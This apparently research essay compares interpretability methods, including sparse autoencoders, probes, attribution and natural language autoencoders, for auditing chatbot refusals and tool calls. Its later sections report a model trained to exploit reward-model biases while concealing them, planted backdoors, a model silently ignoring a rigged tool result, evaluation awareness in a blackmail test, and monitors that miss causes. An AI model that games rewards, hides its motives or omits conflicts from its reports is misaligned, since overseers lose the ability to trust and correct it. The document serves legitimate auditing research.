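Good results on new refusals may be only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. If activations at a control token vary in only 8 to 15 effective dimensions, almost any 256 directions taken from the data can rebuild them. A refusals-only dictionary can also pass the behavioral test without using its latents. Its decoder bias contains what all refusals share, so the bias alone may make the model refuse, and $\rho_{\text{rec}}$ would then be close to 1 with every latent switched off. The auditor should report the score for the bias alone next to the score for the full reconstruction.

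Few effective dimensions also make latents less stable. In artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 features into a two-dimensional plane and spread 80 others across the full space. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the crowded features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found roughly the same plane each time but divided it differently. A dictionary with 256 latents for 8 to 15 dimensions would be even more crowded.

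In a low-dimensional space, the usual stability test could make two unrelated refusal dictionaries appear to agree on most of their latents. With ten dimensions, a random direction has an 88% chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.7 with at least one of 256 other random directions. The chance is 28% in 15 dimensions and practically zero in 3,000. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires a latent's encoder and decoder directions to both match those of the same latent in the other run. Even under this rule, a low-dimensional dictionary would still need a comparison with random directions in the same space.

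The labels may also just restate how the researchers selected the data. "Requests the model should decline" would fit almost any latent in a refusals-only dictionary, so it explains nothing. The sycophancy modes have a related problem because each had its own system prompt. A simple classifier separated the modes perfectly from the activations, but it may have been detecting the prompts. When Jain and colleagues tested it on situations with no character description, it was still right 96.7% of the time, though they acknowledge that it may have been detecting the wording of the situations.

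A label should also predict when the latent fires on new text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write passages similar to those that activated a latent, then checked whether the new passages did too. Of 1,347 latents with very high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages. Human readers judged the passages that failed to activate a latent to be almost as similar to the originals as genuine examples were. The instructor could test an "overdose" latent this way with newly written questions about overdoses.

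*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always appear together in the training activations, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably tell them apart. More careful labeling won't separate them either, so if every refusal that mentions an overdose also names a drug, the instructor needs new prompts with only one of the two.

### A fair comparison

Nobody has yet compared a behavior-conditioned dictionary for refusals with the three alternatives under equal conditions. Such an experiment would use one chat model, one layer and one decision point. Every method could use the same 50,000 refused and 50,000 answered questions, but the behavior-conditioned dictionary would be trained only on the refused ones. The test prompts would come from new sources and include no paraphrases of the training prompts.

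For each test refusal, every method would name up to ten directions:

| Method | Directions it names |
|---|---|
| Refusals-only dictionary | The strongest of its 256 latents |
| General dictionary | The strongest of the 256 latents that best separate refusals from answers |
| Contrast | The best-fitting of several average differences between matched refusals and answers |
| Attribution | The general-dictionary latents with the highest attributions |

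This gives both dictionaries the same number of latents. The experiment should also apply attribution to the refusals-only dictionary. Otherwise, if attribution does better, the cause could be either the general dictionary or the ranking.

Researchers don't know the true causes of natural refusals, so they should also test explanations on refusals whose causes they have planted. They could fine-tune a copy of the model to refuse harmless questions that mention an invented clinic. They could add a rare cause that accounts for one refusal in a hundred, two causes that are each sufficient, two that work only together and a phrase that prevents refusals. People who don't know the causes would read the labels of the chosen directions and say why the model refused. If they named the correct cause for 70% of 200 test refusals, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. The supervised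 directions from the naming task suggest a useful upper limit, since researchers who know the planted causes can compute a direction for each one. Fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than ordinary training, so the experiment should also include natural refusals and use installation, removal and rescue scores to judge their explanations.

Researchers would test each method with the same interventions, at the same layer and with changes of the same size. They would use two judges to check whether the responses are coherent, and would measure performance on mathematics and general knowledge. They would also repeat the training from at least five random starts and, for comparison, include a dictionary with random directions and test random directions of equal length.

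Another test would be to shuffle the labels "refused" and "answered" and rerun every method. Any method that still produces a persuasive explanation is fitting noise. For the refusals-only dictionary, shuffling the labels means training on 50,000 prompts chosen without regard to the model's response. If the resulting dictionary does just as well, training only on refusals has added nothing.

The refusals-only dictionary would be better than the general dictionary if it identified the rare planted cause more often, its latents reappeared across runs, and removing those latents stopped the matching refusals. It would probably do badly on the phrase that prevents refusals, because that phrase hardly ever occurs in its training data. If 256 latents from the general dictionary found the rare cause equally often, there would be little reason to train a separate dictionary on refusals.

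The results would favor the contrast if a few average differences scored higher than ten latents on installation and removal and did less damage to other abilities. Even then, readers would have to be able to tell the cause from those directions. Attribution would have the strongest case if its ranking predicted which latent to remove from each refusal, particularly where the same latent matters in one question and not in another. If attribution worked best on the refusals-only latents, it would make sense to use the two together.

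## What an auditor gains

A method could win that comparison and still be of little use to an auditor, because audits have different aims. The nursing instructor wants to explain one refusal. A hospital planning to give its staff the same chatbot may instead want to find unreported problems, get a warning if a known problem returns, or make sure that a particular problem doesn't exist.

| Audit task | What the auditor starts with | Example |
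|---|---|---|
| Explaining a known incident | One response | Why did the chatbot refuse the paracetamol question? |
| Finding an unsuspected cause | Many responses and no theory | Does anything trigger refusals that nobody has thought of? |
| Watching for recurrence | A known cause | Is the word "overdose" triggering refusals again after an update? |
| Ruling a cause out | A specific suspicion | Can the hospital be sure that a user's poor English doesn't trigger refusals? |

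AI companies increasingly want this kind of help. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on understanding neural networks completely, and now favors research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its priorities are monitoring misaligned behavior that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behavior. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

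### Explaining a known incident

Of the approaches compared so far, attribution followed by interventions suits the instructor best. A refusals-only dictionary could also identify the kind of refusal. Either way, the instructor relies on feature labels, and a plausible label can misdescribe what a feature does.

An experiment with Gemma 3 12B illustrates the risk of mislabeling SAE latents. A researcher gave the model harmful requests, let it respond, then inserted a message described as a well-being check. The message invited the model to end the conversation if it felt "disrespected, upset, uncomfortable" or simply preferred to leave. One SAE latent strongly controlled whether the model left but barely affected whether it refused harmful requests. An auditor might well have labeled this latent "distress" because of the message's wording.

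The feature activated most on definitions, policies and FAQs, which suggested that the model was more likely to leave when it was explaining something. The researcher could test this without editing the activations. Requiring the model to explain its choice more than doubled how often it left, and forbidding an explanation halved it.

The test supports "formal explanation" over "distress", but doesn't show how explaining leads to leaving. Changing the latent's strength left the share of attention on the earlier conversation at about 23 to 24%, which doesn't support the researcher's suspicion that explaining made the model reconsider the harmful request. The results come from only one model and one way of offering an exit. The procedure is the useful part for the instructor. If a latent labeled "self-harm" ranks first for the paracetamol refusal, adding "I'm studying for a pharmacology exam"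 to the question should weaken both the latent and the refusal. If the refusal disappears while the latent stays just as strong, the label or the explanation is probably wrong.

Natural language autoencoders replace the list of labels with a written description of the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $\mathbf{x}$ in place of a token and writes a text $z$ about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training lowers

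$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\mathbf{x})}\big[\|\mathbf{x}-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\big],$$

where $\mathrm{AV}$ is the verbalizer and $\mathrm{AR}$ the reconstructor. Nothing in this loss requires the text to be readable or true. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, which gave the descriptions a readable style, and a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far. The finished autoencoders explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

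The researchers used the method on several incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491, the correct answer, and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and it attended to this earlier answer more than to the tool's result.

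In another incident, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples.

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading, and further training did not reduce their rate. Claims were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several tokens. For the paracetamol question, a verbalizer might therefore produce "a user at risk of self-harm" when the model represents only "overdose". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing those by other means.

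### Watching for recurrence

Once an auditor knows the cause, they can collect examples with and without it and train a classifier. Dictionaries help less with this step. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large evaluations. The first used 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained directly on the activations, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. The second covered 500 concepts. Logistic regression on activations and asking a language model both detected the concepts better than SAE latents did, and prompting and fine-tuning were better than SAE latents for steering.

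Part of the explanation is that an SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually lose some. Latents could still make learning easier if one of them closely matched the concept, but in these evaluations they rarely helped enough.

*Beyond the Black Box* tested the same trade-off on tool calls. The researchers took activations from GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B just before each step of recorded multi-step tasks. They averaged these over the last 32 tokens, encoded them with public SAEs at several layers and trained two probes on the resulting features. The tool-need probe predicts whether the next step requires a tool. For steps that do, the tool-risk probe predicts whether the call is low risk (such as looking something up), medium risk (such as writing a file) or high risk (such as sending an email or deleting an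 account). The researchers then trained the same probes on raw activations.

| Measure | Gemma, raw | Gemma, SAE | GPT-OSS, raw | GPT-OSS, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool need, accuracy | 81.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Tool risk, accuracy | 96.3% | 88.5% | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| Tool risk, macro-F1 | 0.855 | 0.668 | 0.799 | 0.699 |

Macro-F1 gives each risk level equal weight, which matters because most calls are low risk. Always answering "low" would be right 88.8% of the time on the GPT-OSS test, so the SAE probe's 90.3% accuracy is a small improvement. The SAE probe also rated 17 of 69 high-risk calls as low risk, and the raw probe did so for 11 of 83. The main results give lower macro-F1 scores for the SAE probes (0.62 and 0.64), but the published error counts match the appendix figures in the table. The raw and SAE probes were not tested on exactly the same set of steps, so small differences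 between them mean little.

The raw probes led less consistently when tested on a different benchmark without retraining. The SAE probe predicted tool need better than the raw probe for GPT-OSS (87.6% against 84.7%) but worse for Gemma (77.7% against 81.9%). Neither kind of risk probe did well. In one trading task printed in the paper, the SAE probe rated all five steps as high risk, including a request for account information.

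The researchers still prefer the SAE probes because an auditor can inspect their features. This is an advantage, but the features the researchers list are only partly informative. Gemma's top features for risk concern passwords and logging in, which makes sense. GPT-OSS's include "motivation / overcoming challenges", and four of its five top features for tool need are about numbers or measurements. An auditor who learns that a warning came from "numerical values, sequences" still has to work out most of the reason for it.

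The ablations show which latents the probe relies on, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't show whether those latents affect the language model's tool calls, because the model's own activations never changed. On ten steps per model, the researchers set the top latents to zero and ran the probe again. Removing ten latents reversed four of the ten predictions for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 reversed only one for Gemma.

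A probe with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms when the cause it detects is rare. On the GPT-OSS test, the SAE probe flagged 74% of the steps that needed a tool and 23% of those that didn't. Suppose the hospital had a monitor with these error rates for a cause that affects one question in 1,000. In 100,000 questions, it would catch about 74 of the 100 real cases and raise about 23,000 false alarms. The raw probe would catch about 82 and raise about 18,000. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more real cases.

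### Needing a tool and calling one

The tool-need probe was trained on labels from the dataset's reference solution for each step, which record whether a tool was required, not whether the model called one. In a replay of the recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one. The probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions, so it is useful for warning that the model may be about to skip a necessary call, but it doesn't explain why the model calls tools.

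Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured need separately for each model. They gave four models arithmetic problems and factual questions ten times without tools, and counted a tool as needed if the model got the answer wrong at least once. Then they offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model used it. The results for 4,000 arithmetic problems were:

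| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 438 | 140 | 1,526 | 1,896 |
| Qwen3-4B | 253 | 581 | 481 | 2,685 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 419 | 1,204 | 335 | 2,042 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 526 | 1,559 | 600 | 1,315 |

Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14% of the problems and the smallest Llama needed one for 52% of the same problems, so a problem can't have a single "needs a calculator" label that holds for every model. More importantly for an auditor, 78% of Qwen3-8B's calls were unnecessary. A probe that detected need perfectly would output "no tool needed" before those calls. A dictionary trained only on this model's tool calls would mostly describe unnecessary ones.

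Cheng and colleagues also trained one probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call one. Both often worked well, but at the last token before the response, their directions were nearly perpendicular in the late layers. When the researchers traced individual problems, they found that in most mismatches between need and action, the probe identified the need correctly but the model did not act accordingly. They call this a gap between knowing and doing. "Knowing" may be too strong, because a probe can find information that later layers never use, but a gap between the need a probe detects and what the model does is enough to mislead an auditor.

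They then forced two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to follow the need probe on problems held out from training, so the remaining mismatch is the probe's error rate. A useful comparison is the error rate of a model that never calls a tool, which can be computed from their counts as the share of problems on which the model needs one.

| Model and task | Original behavior | Following the probe | Never calling a tool |
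|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 30.5% | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 28.7% | 15.9% | 27.9% |

The last column uses the full datasets. Simply taking away the calculator, without reading any activations, would have produced most of Qwen3-8B's improvement on arithmetic. The Llama results are better evidence that the probe detects when the model needs a tool.

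The hospital faces the same choice when it defines a monitor. It can train a probe to detect dangerous questions or one to detect that the model is about to refuse. Comparing the two could reveal an unjustified refusal, but training a probe on one label and reporting it as the other would hide the problem.

### Finding an unsuspected cause

A probe requires someone to name its target first. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have an advantage here because they list thousands of concepts without anyone choosing them. The researcher then selects the concepts related to an outcome. One study they review used this method on news headlines to find what attracts readers. Its hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from topic models or from asking a language model. Another applied SAEs to human ratings of chatbot responses and found that people often preferred toxic responses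 and tended to reject those that emphasized environmental sustainability.

Imperfect latents can also be useful for discovery. Once a researcher has used an SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract readers, they can label the headlines for protests directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A latent that misses a third of the relevant headlines could still lead the researcher to the right hypothesis, but a monitor built on it would miss those headlines. Peng and colleagues don't rule out using SAEs for known concepts, and they point to some recent successes, especially when cost matters.

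The distinction explains many of the results, but an SAE can find an unknown concept only if it has learned that concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in an audit of a Claude 3.5 Haiku variant with a planted motive. The developers had trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score responses during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The developers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal this. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model's odd habits exploited biases the model had learned about.

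The agent could talk to the model and, in different versions of the experiment, use an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or a search of the training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any version. It had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. Agents with the natural language autoencoder found the connection even without the training data. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned reward-model biases most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, which is also the token whose activations a refusals-only dictionary would use.

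This result favors descriptions over general dictionaries, but with some reservations. The researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the original rules undervalued it. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned the planted documents, even though its own training text didn't include them. When the agent could search the pretraining data, a search for "reward model" usually found the documents almost at once, and the descriptions didn't help.

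The most relevant evidence for a behavior-specific dictionary comes from an earlier audit of the same model, cited by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the misaligned model's own training data, and failed with one trained on a corpus without the invented documents. So the choice of data can affect whether a dictionary contains the cause. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE trained on the model's own data may be little more than a complicated search engine for the incriminating documents.

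An auditor who uses the model's own neurons doesn't have to choose data for training a dictionary. In their November 2026 post, Shone and Dunlap compare every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They apply this to models with planted backdoors, models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, and models that pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data. They report that the comparison helps an auditor find the hidden behavior, including from the weights alone. However, it requires the original model, which the hospital may not have. It is also better suited to finding what fine-tuning changed than to explaining a refusal that both versions would give.

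### Ruling a cause out

If none of these methods finds a cause, it may be absent, or the method may have missed it. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the cause exists before the audit, $s$ the chance that the method finds it if it exists, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. After an audit that finds nothing,

$$P(\text{cause}\mid\text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

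Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that poor English triggers refusals, and the method's false-alarm rate is 5%. If the method finds 95% of such causes, a clean result lowers the probability to 1.3%. If it finds only 60%, a clean result lowers it to 9.5%. Nobody knows the detection rate $s$ for natural refusals, so the hospital would have to estimate it from models with planted causes.

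For a refusals-only dictionary, $s$ may be close to zero for the causes that matter most, because the decoder bias absorbs anything common to all refusals, and a feature that prevents refusals rarely appears in the data.

Natural language autoencoders can also miss a cause. In the Haiku audit, descriptions from one trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models, although they often mentioned specific biases. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being evaluated, the researchers read descriptions at 50 randomly chosen tokens per response. They detected this recognition less often in a blackmail scenario than a grader that read the model's words, apparently because the relevant passage was short and the sample usually missed it.

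Reading the output can also give false assurance. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of them appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model that fails a test of that knowledge may still have it.

If the hospital suspects that a feature of the prompt matters, it can test this more directly. For example, it could rewrite 1,000 medical questions in poor English and compare the responses with those to the originals. If none changes from an answer to a refusal, the true rate of such changes is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, since the upper limit is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ pairs with no change. A list of active latents provides no comparable guarantee, though this one covers only similar questions and the kinds of errors the hospital introduced.

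### Costs and false assurance

No study has tried all these approaches on the same audit, so the ratings below are judgments from the available evidence.

| Approach | Known incident | Unsuspected cause | Recurrence | Ruling out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals-only dictionary | Fair for the kind of refusal | Promising but untested | Weak | Poor |
| General dictionary | Fair | Good if it has the concept | Fair | Poor |
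| Contrast or raw probe | Fair | Weak | Good | Fair with matched prompts |
| Attribution | Good with follow-up tests | Fair | Weak | Poor |
| Natural language autoencoder | Good for hypotheses | Good | Too slow for all traffic | Poor |

The costs differ as much as the results do.

| Approach | Main cost | How it can falsely reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals-only dictionary | Collecting tens of thousands of refusals | Its latents omit what all refusals share |
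| General dictionary | Little if a public one exists | It has no latent for the cause |
| Contrast or raw probe | Labeled or matched examples | The label describes something else |
| Attribution | A backward pass per response, then ablations | A backup replaces the cause, or the gradient is flat |
| Natural language autoencoder | Training two language models | The description leaves the cause out |

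The main stage of training a natural language autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 processors. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens of output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A linear probe needs only one multiplication per coordinate of the activation. The hospital could run a probe on every question and generate descriptions only for the few that the probe flags.

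Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Monitoring activations is becoming more important because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves auditors less to read in the output.

### What a behavior-specific dictionary would have to add

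The most promising use of a refusals-only dictionary is to find kinds of refusal that nobody expected. An auditor could find refusals about overdoses, weapons and copyright by asking a language model to sort the refused questions, which takes much less work than collecting 50,000 refusals and requires no access to activations. If the dictionary's latents only reproduce these topics, the auditor gains nothing from training it.

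To help an auditor, a dictionary trained only on the activations that precede a behaviour would have to reveal something that the questions themselves don't show. For example, a latent might link questions about paracetamol, fireworks and driving lessons because the model represents all three users as children. The auditor could test this by stating the user's age. The dictionary would also have to find such links more often than a general dictionary of the same size, which may already have a latent for children.

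Even a very good dictionary of this kind covers only a behavior that somebody has chosen and can recognize in the output. The hospital could build one for refusals, another for sycophantic agreement and a third for tool calls, and none would flag a chatbot that starts answering in Russian. The misaligned Haiku is a harder case because some of its habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, looked harmless on their own, so nobody would have thought to collect 50,000 recipes with chocolate in them to build a dictionary.
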